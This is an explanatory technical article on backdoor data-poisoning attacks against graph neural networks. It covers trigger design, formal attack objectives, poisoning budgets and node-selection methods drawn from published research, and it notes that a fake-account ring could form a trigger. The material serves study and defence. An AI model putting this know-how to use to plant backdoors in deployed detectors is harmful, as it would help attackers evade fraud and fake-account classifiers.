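# Data-poisoning backdoors in graph neural networks: generating the poisoned data, training on it, and activating the backdoor

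## What is a backdoor in a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of things and the connections between them. A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants in the model before it goes into use. The backdoored model handles ordinary inputs about as well as a clean one. When an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model instead gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Most published attacks plant the backdoor by data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a small part of the model's training data.

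The technique comes from image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. That attack, BadNets, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the trained classifier gave the new label to any image with the patch. Two groups applied the idea to graphs in June 2020, and each described its own attack as the first. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that inserts the same pattern of connections into some of the training graphs. The attack in *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) modifies a pre-trained model and adapts the trigger to each graph. As of early 2025, the threat had been shown only in research, according to *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

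### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a social network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are friendships. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) lists traffic forecasting, drug discovery, social network analysis and recommender systems among the areas where GNNs have already had an effect.

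Two tables hold the data. The adjacency matrix has one row and one column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 where they do not. The node-feature matrix has one row of numbers for each node, which might record the age of an account or the chemical element of an atom. Suppose that a tiny network has three accounts, P, Q and R, that P and R each have a link to Q but none to each other, and that each account has a single feature, with the values 1, 2 and 6. Then

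$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\6\end{pmatrix}.$$

A GNN processes these tables in layers. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, a 2017 paper of that title, brought at least eight existing models under one description: each node receives a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and updates its own representation with the result. In the notation of Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of attacks on GNNs, one layer is

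$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(W^{(l)}\cdot\phi\left(h_v^{(l)},\{h_u^{(l)} \mid u\in N(v)\}\right)\right).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $l$ layers, $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's features, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $\phi$ combines the node's representation with those of its neighbours, for instance by taking their mean. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights, which training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function.

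For the three accounts, let $\phi$ be the mean of a node's own value and its neighbours' values, let the weight be 2, and let $\sigma$ replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The mean for P is 1.5, from 1 and 2, and the weight doubles it to 3. The mean for Q is 3, from 1, 2 and 6, which doubles to 6. The mean for R is 4, from 2 and 6, which doubles to 8. A second layer with the same weight repeats the procedure on these new values.

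| Node | Neighbours | Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Q | P, R | 2 | 6 | 11.3 |
| R | Q | 6 | 8 | 14 |

P's value does not depend on R after one layer, but it does after two, because Q's value by then includes R's feature. If R's feature were 12 instead of 6, P would still be 3 after the first layer, but it would be 13 instead of 9 after the second. Xi and colleagues point out that in a GNN with K layers, a node can influence only nodes up to K links away. An attacker who controls R can therefore change the model's representation of P without modifying P. An attacker on an image classifier can't do this, because the classifier doesn't take one image as input when classifying another.

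Working models use many numbers per node and a matrix of weights, and they differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours' numbers. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many links each of the two nodes has. Graph attention networks learn from the data how much each neighbour should count.

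### Three tasks and two settings

The task determines how the model uses the final representations. In graph classification, it pools the representations of all the nodes into one and assigns a single label to the whole graph, such as "toxic" to a molecule. In node classification, it assigns a label to each node, such as "illicit" to one payment in a network of payments. In link prediction, or edge classification, it takes two nodes and predicts whether a link between them exists or will appear, or what kind of link it is. Yang and colleagues' 2025 survey illustrates all three with road traffic, where congestion in an area is a property of the graph, a change of speed belongs to a node, and the flow between two points belongs to an edge. A poisoned sample, the unit that the attacker alters, is therefore a graph, a node or a pair of nodes, depending on the task.

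A second distinction is whether the test items were present during training. In the inductive setting, they are new. For example, a detector of toxic molecules learns from one collection of molecules and then classifies others. Most graph classification is inductive. In the transductive setting, as *Exploiting Transductive Property of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks with Less Labeling Effort* (2021) defines it, the model only has to classify unlabelled items that were present during training. In one test by Xi and colleagues, the data are a single network of 5,664 Bitcoin transactions, a fifth of which are labelled, and the model must predict the labels of the rest.

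Node classification can be transductive or inductive. The original GCN was transductive. GraphSAGE, the method of *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), learns a general rule for combining neighbours' features and can apply it to nodes that join the network later. An inductive backdoor has to work on nodes or graphs that were absent from training. In the transductive setting, the nodes that the attacker wants misclassified are already in the training graph, where message passing mixes their features with those of other nodes.

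### Backdoors, ordinary poisoning and evasion

Poisoning is the general name for attacks on the training stage, and a backdoor is one possible result. The oldest kind of poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse. NIST cites an attack on spam filters that added spam messages full of words from legitimate mail to the training set, so that the filter began to reject legitimate mail as well. Such damage shows up in the standard performance figures. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants those figures to stay the same, because a model that fails on a clean validation set may never be used. NIST also lists targeted poisoning, which changes the prediction for a few test items chosen in advance, whereas a backdoor works on any input into which the attacker can put the trigger.

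A backdoor attack differs from an evasion attack in that the attacker prepares the model beforehand to respond to a trigger. In evasion, the attacker does not interfere with training, but searches for a small change to a test input that makes the finished model give a wrong answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, evasion on graphs needs a separately optimised change for every test graph and has limited success when the attacker does not know the model, while their backdoor reuses one trigger. A backdoor does not have to reuse one trigger, however, since Xi and colleagues tailor theirs to each graph.

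An attacker must intervene twice, once before deployment to plant the backdoor and once after to activate it. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, but it also notes that an attacker who controls the training code can plant a backdoor.

### The three stages in one example

In their survey, Yang and colleagues divide the attack into poisoned data generation, backdoor model training and backdoor activation. (The introduction refers to "two primary phases" but lists three; the 2025 version has the right count.) The fake-account experiment of Zhang and colleagues includes all three stages.

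The dataset covered 1,481 Twitter accounts. For each one, the researchers built a graph of the account, its followers and the accounts it follows. Each graph had the label "fake" or "genuine", and the graphs averaged about 63 nodes. The task was therefore inductive graph classification. The researchers used 987 of the graphs, or two thirds, for training.

*Poisoned data generation.* The researchers, acting as the attacker, picked 5% of the training graphs at random, about 49. In each, they chose 13 accounts and replaced the links among them with the trigger, a randomly drawn pattern that links roughly four out of five possible pairs. They then set the graph's label to "genuine", whatever it had been.

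*Backdoor training.* A GNN learned from all 987 graphs in the ordinary way. The poisoned graphs had little in common except the pattern and the label, and the model learned to associate the two. An attacker with more access could have interfered with the training itself, for instance by choosing the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

To activate the backdoor, the researchers inserted the same pattern into the graphs of the fake accounts held back for testing. The model then classified 82% of these accounts (about 200 of 245) as genuine. Someone running a ring of fake accounts could create the pattern by having the accounts follow one another in the right arrangement.

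That 82% is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. It is normally measured only on inputs whose true class is not the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. It was 71% for a model trained on the unaltered data and 69% for the backdoored one. An attacker wants a high ASR and an unchanged clean accuracy, so judging an attack requires both figures. Terms vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for the model trained on unaltered data and call the backdoored model's figure "backdoor accuracy", while Xi and colleagues report the difference between the two as the "clean accuracy drop".

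Zhang and colleagues also measured the effects of the trigger and the poisoning separately. A model trained on clean data misclassified 19% of the fake accounts as genuine. Adding the trigger to the test graphs without poisoning the training data raised this to 24%, and poisoning without the trigger at test time raised it to 28%. Using both raised it to 82%, so neither evasion nor general damage to the model explains the attack's success on this dataset. However, the detector was weak. It was right only 71% of the time on data where close to half of the accounts were fake, so a two-point loss in accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

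### Who the attacker may be

In the Twitter experiment, the attacker could change only graphs and labels. Attackers in other papers can do more or less than this, depending on their assumed position. Four positions cover most of the literature.

| Attacker | Training data | Labels | Training procedure and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor of data | The part they supply, at most the whole dataset | In some cases | No control |
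| Hired trainer | All | All | Full control |
| Publisher of a pretrained model | Their own pretraining data, not the victim's | Not the victim's | Control of pretraining, none of later tuning |
| Participant in shared training | Their own share | Their own, or none | The updates they send |

All four must also be able to put the trigger into an input once the model is in use.

The contributor is the least powerful of these attackers. Zhang and colleagues consider a company that collects training graphs from its users, some of whom work for the attacker. In *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), which deals with graphs that have several types of node and link, a malicious data provider supplies part or all of the dataset but knows neither the victim's model nor how the victim will train it. Papers differ on whether the attacker can change labels. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks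 with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025), the attacker may assign the target label to poisoned nodes, up to a fixed budget. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the attacker can only attach a small number of triggers and cannot change labels or existing nodes and edges. The stricter assumption is often more believable, because public graph data may come without labels. In that case, as *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) argues, the victim assigns the labels privately and the contributor can't change them. An attack that leaves every label correct is called a clean-label attack.

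The attacker can be a trainer hired by a victim who has clean data but lacks the computing power to train a model on it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), a paper on backdoors in general, describes how the victim specifies the architecture, hands over the dataset and gets back a compromised model. The trainer can poison samples, relabel them, and rewrite the training code. The victim can test the returned model on clean data, but a good backdoor passes that test.

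Some attackers publish a model or a component for strangers to use. In the attack by Xi and colleagues, the attacker changes the parameters of a pretrained GNN and releases it for others to build on. The attacker leaves the architecture alone, because anyone who compared it with the specification would notice a change. A user then adds a classifier and tunes the system for their own task, in ways the attacker cannot foresee, although the attacker does have some of the task's data, often as little as 1%. In *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025), the attacker controls the whole pretraining of a graph foundation model, a large model meant for reuse across many tasks, but has no information about any of those tasks. In *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025), the pretrained model is trustworthy and the attacker publishes only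 a prompt, a small learned component that adapts the model to a task. This attacker controls less of the system, but the paper assumes they can see the user's labelled training set, which a stranger on an open-source platform would seldom have.

Shared training usually means federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. Each party trains on its own graphs and sends the resulting parameters to a server, which combines them. If a participant poisons its own graphs, the parameters it sends carry the backdoor, and the server cannot inspect the graphs because it never receives them. In vertical federated learning, different parties hold the features and the labels. A participant may therefore have no access to labels, but *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* reports effective attacks from only four nodes of the target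 class.

Papers often summarise these assumptions by calling the attacker white-box, grey-box or black-box. Yang and colleagues define a white-box attacker as having full access to the model and its training, a black-box attacker as having only queries and some training samples, and a grey-box attacker as falling in between. Other papers use the terms more loosely. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* describes an attacker who sees part of the training data but does not know the victim's model as grey-box, while *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* describes an attacker with the same knowledge as black-box. Only the first paper's attacker may change labels.

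## How is the attack stated formally?

The survey by Yang and colleagues gives one set of equations for all three tasks. Let $\mathcal D$ be the training set, made up of samples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. To generate the poisoned data, the attacker draws a subset $\mathcal D_t$ from the training set, inserts the trigger $\Delta$ into every sample in the subset, and changes each label to the target class $y_t$:

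$$\mathcal D_t\sim\mathcal D,\qquad |\mathcal D_t|=\gamma\,|\mathcal D|,$$

$$\mathcal D_t=\{(x_i+\Delta,\;y_t)\mid (x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal D_t\}.$$

Vertical bars count the members of a set, so the poisoning rate $\gamma$ fixes how many samples the attacker alters. Backdoor training then chooses the model's parameters:

$$\mathrm{GNN}_\theta=\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal L\big(\mathrm{GNN}(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),\qquad (x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal D.$$

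Here $\theta$ is all the numbers that training adjusts, including the weights $W^{(l)}$, and "arg min" means the values of $\theta$ that make the loss $\mathcal L$ smallest. A common loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sample's label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Since a poisoned sample has the label $y_t$, training can reduce the loss on that sample only by raising the probability of the target class. A hired trainer can also choose the loss and how to minimise it.

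After training, activation should satisfy two conditions:

$$\mathrm{GNN}(x_i+\Delta)=y_t,\qquad \mathrm{GNN}(x_i)=y_i.$$

These equations are a convenient summary, and several attack papers use similar ones. But taken literally, they don't describe an attack that anyone could carry out on a graph.

### Inserting a trigger into a graph

The expression $x_i+\Delta$ makes sense for images of the same size because every pixel has a fixed position, so the attacker can add one grid of numbers to another. Nodes in a graph have no fixed positions, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and graphs differ in size. In their Twitter experiment, the trigger's adjacency matrix has 13 rows, while the average account's has about 63. The order of the rows is arbitrary, so nothing determines which 13 of the 63 nodes should line up with the trigger. Even if the sizes matched, adding a 1 to an existing 1 would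 give a 2, which is not a valid entry.

Xi and colleagues replace the plus sign with a mixing function, $m(G;g)$, which takes a graph $G$ and a trigger $g$ and returns $G$ with $g$ in it. Their version looks for the part of $G$ that has as many nodes as $g$ and can be turned into $g` with the fewest added or deleted links, then replaces it with $g$. In the Twitter attack, $m$ picks the nodes at random and replaces the links among them. Both versions leave the number of nodes unchanged. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) attaches new nodes and keeps all the original links. The graph-level attack in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the features of some existing nodes and none of the links.

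For node classification, the usual notation is an attachment operator, $a(v,g)$, which connects the trigger $g$ to the node $v$. The trigger alone does not determine how it is attached. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the DPGBA attack with three-node triggers. On Cora, a small citation network, the attack learned to connect each trigger to its poisoned node by one link. On OGB-arxiv, a much larger one, it learned to use three links, one for each trigger node.

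### The data that the model learns from

The survey uses $\mathcal D_t$ for the chosen samples both before and after the attacker alters them, and $\mathcal D$ for both the original and the poisoned training set. A reader could therefore conclude that the model trains on the original data, in which case there would be no backdoor. Another possible misreading is that the attacker adds altered copies and leaves the originals in place. In fact the altered samples replace their originals. Dong and colleagues write the training objective in a form that makes this clear. With the mixing function in place of their own trigger function, it is

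$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\left(\sum_{(G_i,y_i)\in\mathcal D\setminus\mathcal D_t}\ell\big(f_\theta(G_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{(G_i,y_i)\in\mathcal D_t}\ell\big(f_\theta(m(G_i;g)),y_t\big)\right).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss on a single sample, and $\mathcal D\setminus\mathcal D_t$ is the part of the training set that the attacker did not change. Khan and colleagues average the losses instead of summing them, which does not change the best $\theta$. Their attack uses several triggers at once, each with its own target class, so their version has a separate poisoned part for each trigger.

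### Activation as a rate

The activation conditions describe an attack that always succeeds on a model that makes no errors on clean inputs. Training minimises the total loss over the training data, but a low total loss does not guarantee the intended output for every new input, with or without a trigger. On most real data, including the Twitter graphs, even a clean model cannot satisfy $\mathrm{GNN}(x_i)=y_i$ for every input.

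Xi and colleagues use a more reasonable condition, which is that the backdoored model should give the same answers as the clean one on inputs without a trigger, mistakes included. Even this holds only approximately. Papers therefore report rates. For a set $S$ of test graphs whose true class is not the target, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G_i\in S}\mathbb 1\big[f_{\theta^*}(m(G_i;g))=y_t\big],$$

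where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ideal condition corresponds to an ASR of 100%, and Zhang and colleagues reached 82% on Twitter.

The conditions also don't cover how a clean model responds to the trigger. A pattern that made every model, poisoned or not, predict the target class would satisfy both conditions, but that would be evasion, not a backdoor. A complete definition would add that the clean model does not usually predict the target class when the trigger is present. The Twitter attack meets this requirement reasonably well, since only 24% of the fake accounts got past the clean model with the trigger.

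### The Twitter attack in numbers

Of the 987 training graphs, 489 were labeled "fake" and 498 "genuine". With $\gamma=5\%$, the model trains on 938 clean graphs and 49 poisoned ones, so the loss has about 19 times as many clean terms as poisoned terms.

Zhang and colleagues set the trigger's size to 20% of the average number of nodes, rounded up. The average is 63.1, so the trigger has $t=\lceil 0.2\times63.1\rceil=13$ nodes. Among 13 nodes there are

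$$\frac{13\times12}{2}=78$$

pairs. The trigger's density, which is the share of pairs that have a link, is 0.8 on average. The researchers drew a link for each pair independently with that probability, which gives about 62 links, though a particular draw could easily have three or four more or fewer.

Most of these links already exist, because the clean Twitter graphs are dense, with links between 52% of pairs of accounts on average. Thirteen accounts chosen at random would typically have about 41 links among them, so replacing those with the trigger adds about 30 links and removes about 8. A graph of average size has nearly 2,000 pairs, of which the attacker changes about 2%. The node features change as well, because each node's only feature in this experiment is its number of links. If a graph has fewer than 13 nodes, however, the trigger replaces the whole graph.

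The attacker also changes the labels of only about half the poisoned graphs, because it chooses them at random from both classes. It relabels about $49\times489/987\approx24$ graphs, or 2.5% of the training set. The other 25 or so already have the target label, so they receive a trigger but keep a correct label. In *BadImplant*, the attacker poisons only graphs outside the target class, so every poisoned graph gets a false label. The same $\gamma$ would then produce about twice as many false labels on a dataset like this one.

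### Node classification as a two-level problem

In the Twitter attack, the attacker draws a trigger before training and never revises it. Many later attacks search for a good trigger instead, and the formal statement then has to include the search. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, give such a statement for their attack, UGBA. It concerns inductive node classification in a graph where only a few nodes have labels:

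$$\min_{\mathcal V_P,\,\theta_g}\;\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal V_U}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(a(\mathcal G_C^i,g_i)),\,y_t\big)$$

subject to

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathcal G_C^i),y_i\big)+\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal V_P}\ell\big(f_\theta(a(\mathcal G_C^i,g_i)),y_t\big),$$

$$|\mathcal V_P|\le\Delta_P,\qquad |g_i|<\Delta_g,\qquad \min_{(u,w)\in\mathcal E_B^i}\mathrm{sim}(u,w)\ge T.$$

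| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal V_L$ | Nodes that have labels |
| $\mathcal V_P$ | Poisoned nodes |
| $\mathcal V_U$ | Nodes on which the attacker tries out the triggers |
| $\mathcal G_C^i$ | Computation graph of node $v_i$: the surrounding nodes and links that affect its prediction |
| $g_i$ | Trigger for node $v_i$ |
| $\theta_g$ | Parameters of the generator that produces the triggers |
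| $\Delta_P,\ \Delta_g$ | Limits on the number of poisoned nodes and on the size of a trigger |
| $\mathcal E_B^i$ | Links inside the trigger and between it and $v_i$ |
| $T$ | Lowest similarity allowed between two linked nodes |

The line that defines $\theta^*$ describes the victim's training. The attacker can't set $\theta^*$, but can influence it by choosing which nodes to poison and what triggers to attach. The top line is the attacker's aim, which is for the trained model to assign the target class to as many nodes as possible once they have triggers. It has no term for clean accuracy because the attacker leaves that to the victim, whose training already includes the correctly labelled nodes. In the inductive setting, the test nodes do not exist yet, so the attacker uses the unlabelled nodes of the training graph, $\mathcal V_U$, in their place. In the transductive setting, $\mathcal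 V_U$ would be the actual targets.

The last constraint is there to avoid detection. In a graph with homophily, a link between very dissimilar nodes looks suspicious, and a defender could delete it. The constraint uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Problems of this kind are hard to solve exactly, because each candidate trigger leads to a different trained model. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, write poisoning in a more general form:

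$$\min_{\tilde{\mathcal G},\,\theta}\;\mathcal L_{att}(\theta,\tilde{\mathcal G})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tilde{\mathcal G}\in\mathcal A(\mathcal G),\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\mathcal L(\theta',\tilde{\mathcal G}).$$

$\mathcal A(\mathcal G)$ is the set of all graphs that the attacker could make from the clean graph $\mathcal G$, and $\mathcal L_{att}$ measures how far the attacker is from the goal. Gosch and colleagues point out that such problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Dai and colleagues approximate a solution by choosing the nodes first and then training the trigger generator against a surrogate model.

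### Nodes are not separate samples

In graph classification, poisoning one training graph does not change the others, but nodes within a single graph affect one another through message passing. In the earlier example, account Q is linked to both P and R. Suppose the attacker attaches a trigger node with the feature value 10 to Q. After two layers, P's value rises from 9 to 12.5 and R's from 14 to 17.5, although the attacker attached nothing to either.

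The split between clean and poisoned samples is therefore less sharp than in the formulas. Dai and colleagues' training objective uses the clean computation graph for every labelled node, which is accurate only for nodes far enough from all the triggers. The effect can also work against the attacker, because a false label on a node with many neighbours can spoil the predictions for those neighbours. UGBA therefore takes the number of links into account when choosing nodes.

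In node classification, "relabelling" often means giving a label to a node that had none. UGBA picks its poisoned nodes from the unlabelled ones and gives them the target label, so the victim's objective keeps all of its original terms and gains one for each poisoned node. This may be easier in practice than changing a label that someone else has assigned. Dai and colleagues give the example of a social network that learns to detect malicious users from reports by other users, where an attacker can simply submit reports. Dong and colleagues, however, assume that all the training nodes have labels, and their attacker replaces some of those labels, as in graph classification.

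### A share of what?

Node-level papers usually state the attacker's budget, $\Delta_P$, as a number of nodes. A count is a natural measure of the attacker's effort, since each poisoned node needs its own trigger and label. It also avoids having to choose which set of nodes a percentage refers to, a choice that can change the figure tenfold.

Dai and colleagues poisoned 160 of the 169,343 nodes in OGB-arxiv, or 0.09%, which they describe as a very small cost. The percentage is higher relative to the number of labelled nodes, because they kept a fifth of the nodes for testing and labelled only 10%. If that means 10% of the whole dataset, about 16,900 nodes were labelled, and 160 is 0.9% of that number. If it means 10% of the training graph, the share is 1.2%. The table uses the first reading for all four of their datasets.

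| Dataset | Nodes | Poisoned nodes | Share of all nodes | Relative to labelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10 | 0.37% | 3.7% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 40 | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 80 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 160 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The share of all nodes matters to someone searching the graph by hand for a trigger. The comparison with labelled nodes is more informative about the effect on training, because unlabelled nodes contribute no term to the loss. Even that comparison may understate the attacker's influence. OGB-arxiv has 40 classes, so equal-sized classes would each have about 420 labelled nodes. An extra 160 nodes with the target label would then increase the number of labelled nodes in the target class by more than a third.

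Budgets also differ between papers that use the same datasets. Yang, Tang and colleagues poisoned 10 nodes in Cora and 40 in Pubmed, as Dai and colleagues did. But they poisoned 160 in Flickr, twice as many as Dai and colleagues, and 565 in OGB-arxiv, three and a half times as many, so the two papers' success rates on these larger datasets are not directly comparable. Gosch and colleagues instead define the budget as the fraction $\epsilon$ of all nodes, labelled or not, whose features the attacker controls. A 1% budget on OGB-arxiv would then be almost 1,700 nodes.

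### Link prediction

For link prediction, the sample is a pair of nodes and the label is whether a link joins them. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Link-Backdoor*, describe their paper as the first to formulate the attack for this task:

$$f_{\hat\theta}(\hat G,E_T)=\hat T,\qquad f_{\hat\theta}(G)=f_\theta(G),$$

$$\text{where}\quad\hat G=M(G,g),\quad |A_g|\le Q_A,\quad |X_g|\le Q_X.$$

$E_T$ is the target pair, and $\hat T$ is the answer the attacker wants, which in the experiments is "linked" for a pair that has no link. $f_\theta$ and $f_{\hat\theta}$ are the clean and backdoored models, and $M$ is the mixing function. $Q_A$ and $Q_X$ limit how many of the trigger's links and features the attacker may change.

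The trigger includes the two nodes of the target pair and some new nodes that the attacker adds. The experiments use two new nodes and allow at most five links in the trigger. Four nodes form six pairs, but the attacker may not change the link between the two target nodes because that is what the model predicts. That leaves five possible links, so the five-link limit has no effect.

Sun, Dai and Wu (2024), in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, reduce the trigger to a single new node. The attacker connects it to both nodes in each chosen unlinked pair and changes the pair's state to "linked". To activate the backdoor, the attacker connects the trigger node to both nodes in another unlinked pair. This gives the pair a common neighbour, which some older link-prediction methods treat as evidence of a link. A clean model might respond to the trigger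 in the same way, so the missing condition on clean models matters especially for this attack.

Sun and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of *nodes*. At a rate of 1%, the attacker poisons about 27 pairs in Cora, which has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 links. This is equal to 0.5% of the number of links and less than 0.001% of the roughly 3.7 million unlinked pairs. In CS, a denser network with 18,333 nodes and 327,576 links, the same rate means 183 poisoned pairs, equal to 0.06% of the number of links.

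The lowest poisoning rate Sun and colleagues tested was 0.2%, about five pairs in Cora, and the ASR was still between 75% and 95%, depending on the model. They compare their results at 1% with those of Zheng and colleagues at 10%, but their attack needs a tenth as many poisoned pairs only if both percentages have the same denominator.

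## Which samples are poisoned, how many, and must their labels change?

Attacks on node classification in large graphs can need hundreds or thousands of poisoned samples, unlike Sun and colleagues' attack on link prediction. A better trigger or a better choice of nodes greatly reduces that number.

### How many samples does an attack need?

Dai and colleagues varied the number of poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv from 80 to 2,400, using GraphSAGE as the victim's model and triggers of three nodes. They tested three earlier attacks, choosing the poisoned nodes at random in each. SBA-Samp and SBA-Gen attach a randomly drawn trigger, as Zhang and colleagues do. SBA-Samp copies the features of the trigger nodes from real nodes, while SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the real features. GTA, the attack of Xi and colleagues, generates a separate trigger for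 each poisoned node.

| Poisoned nodes | ASR of SBA-Samp | ASR of SBA-Gen | ASR of GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

GTA did slightly better with 80 poisoned nodes than SBA-Samp did with 800, so a good trigger can make up for a small budget. Each extra node also adds less as the budget grows. GTA's ASR rose by 25 points when 160 nodes were added to the first 80, but only by 12 points when 1,600 were added to 800.

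The figures for the two weaker attacks are rough. In a second test with 2,400 nodes and the same stated settings, Dai and colleagues got 61.0% for SBA-Samp and 70.8% for SBA-Gen, both about 15 points lower than in the first, and they do not explain the difference. Clean accuracy in the second test was between 65.1% and 65.6% for the backdoored models and 65.5% for a clean one, so a victim who checked only accuracy would have missed a large amount of poison. The 2,400 poisoned nodes are only 1.4% of the graph, but they equal about 14% of the number of labelled nodes.

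The number of poisoned nodes an attacker needs also depends on the victim's model. With 160 poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv, GTA had an ASR of 55.5% on GraphSAGE, 75.2% on a GCN and 94.3% on a graph attention network. GTA did about as well on the attention network with 160 poisoned nodes as it did on GraphSAGE with 2,400. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim will train can't be sure how many nodes will be enough.

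On a small graph, a strong attack needs very few. Yang, Tang and colleagues poisoned between 10 and 160 nodes in Cora with DPGBA, which trains its triggers to resemble the graph's ordinary nodes. These are the results without any defence:

| Poisoned nodes | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| 20 | 96.6% | 80.7% |
| 40 | 94.7% | 80.7% |
| 80 | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| 160 | 98.7% | 78.1% |

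The dip at 40 nodes is probably noise. Another of their experiments, with 10 nodes and the same trigger size, gave an ASR of 94.4% instead of 92.4%, so differences of about two points mean little. Clean accuracy fell by more than that, and more steadily. Poisoning sixteen times as many nodes raised the ASR by six points but lowered clean accuracy by four, a poor trade for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

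Clean accuracy fell on Cora but not on OGB-arxiv, probably because the attack on Cora altered more of the graph. On Cora, the attack poisons 160 nodes (6% of the graph) and gives each one three trigger nodes. These 480 new nodes increase the node count by 18%. On OGB-arxiv, the trigger nodes for 2,400 poisoned nodes increase it by about 4%.

### Which samples should the attacker choose?

Selecting nodes at random requires no knowledge of the graph, but it can waste part of the poisoning budget. Dai and colleagues point out that the attacker may poison several nodes from the same cluster of very similar nodes, which gains little over poisoning one of them.

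Another option is to poison central nodes, as the 2021 attack GBAST does by choosing nodes that have many links and short paths to the rest of the graph. Dai and colleagues compared GBAST with their own attack, UGBA, on Pubmed with a GCN as the victim's model. GBAST's ASR was 55.1% and UGBA's was 96.3%. Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of nodes, but the two attacks also construct their triggers differently. That difference may explain much of the gap, since GTA reached 92.8% on the same dataset and model while choosing nodes at random.

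UGBA's method is to choose nodes that are typical of different parts of the graph. If the model assigns the target class to a typical node with a trigger, it will probably do the same to the many nodes that resemble it. The attacker first trains a GCN on the available labels, which gives every node a representation and a predicted class. For each predicted class except the target, the attacker then sorts the unlabelled nodes into $K$ clusters with K-means, a standard method that groups points around $K$ centres. Finally, each node gets a score:

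$$m(v_i)=\lVert h_i-h_c\rVert_2+\lambda\,\deg(v_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is the node's representation, $h_c$ is the centre of its cluster, $\deg(v_i)$ is its number of links, and $\lambda$ sets how much the links count. The second term is there to limit the damage to neighbours. With $C$ classes and a budget of $\Delta_P$ nodes, the attacker takes

$$n=\frac{\Delta_P}{(C-1)K}$$

nodes from each cluster. Pubmed has three classes, so a budget of 40 nodes and ten clusters per class would give two nodes per cluster. On other datasets, the result needs rounding. Cora has seven classes and a budget of 10, so even a single cluster per class gives 1.67 nodes.

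The published rule for using the score appears to contain a mistake. Dai and colleagues write, in both the main text and the appendix, that the attacker takes the nodes with the highest scores. But the nodes they want are close to the centre of their cluster, which makes the first term small, and have few links, which makes the second term small, so they have the *lowest* scores. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, a typical node at distance 0.5 with 4 links scores 0.7, while an unusual node at distance 2 with 30 links scores 3.5, so an attacker following the printed rule would choose the unusual node. Dai and colleagues have published their code and the lists of nodes they selected for each dataset, so others can repeat the experiments without relying on the printed rule.

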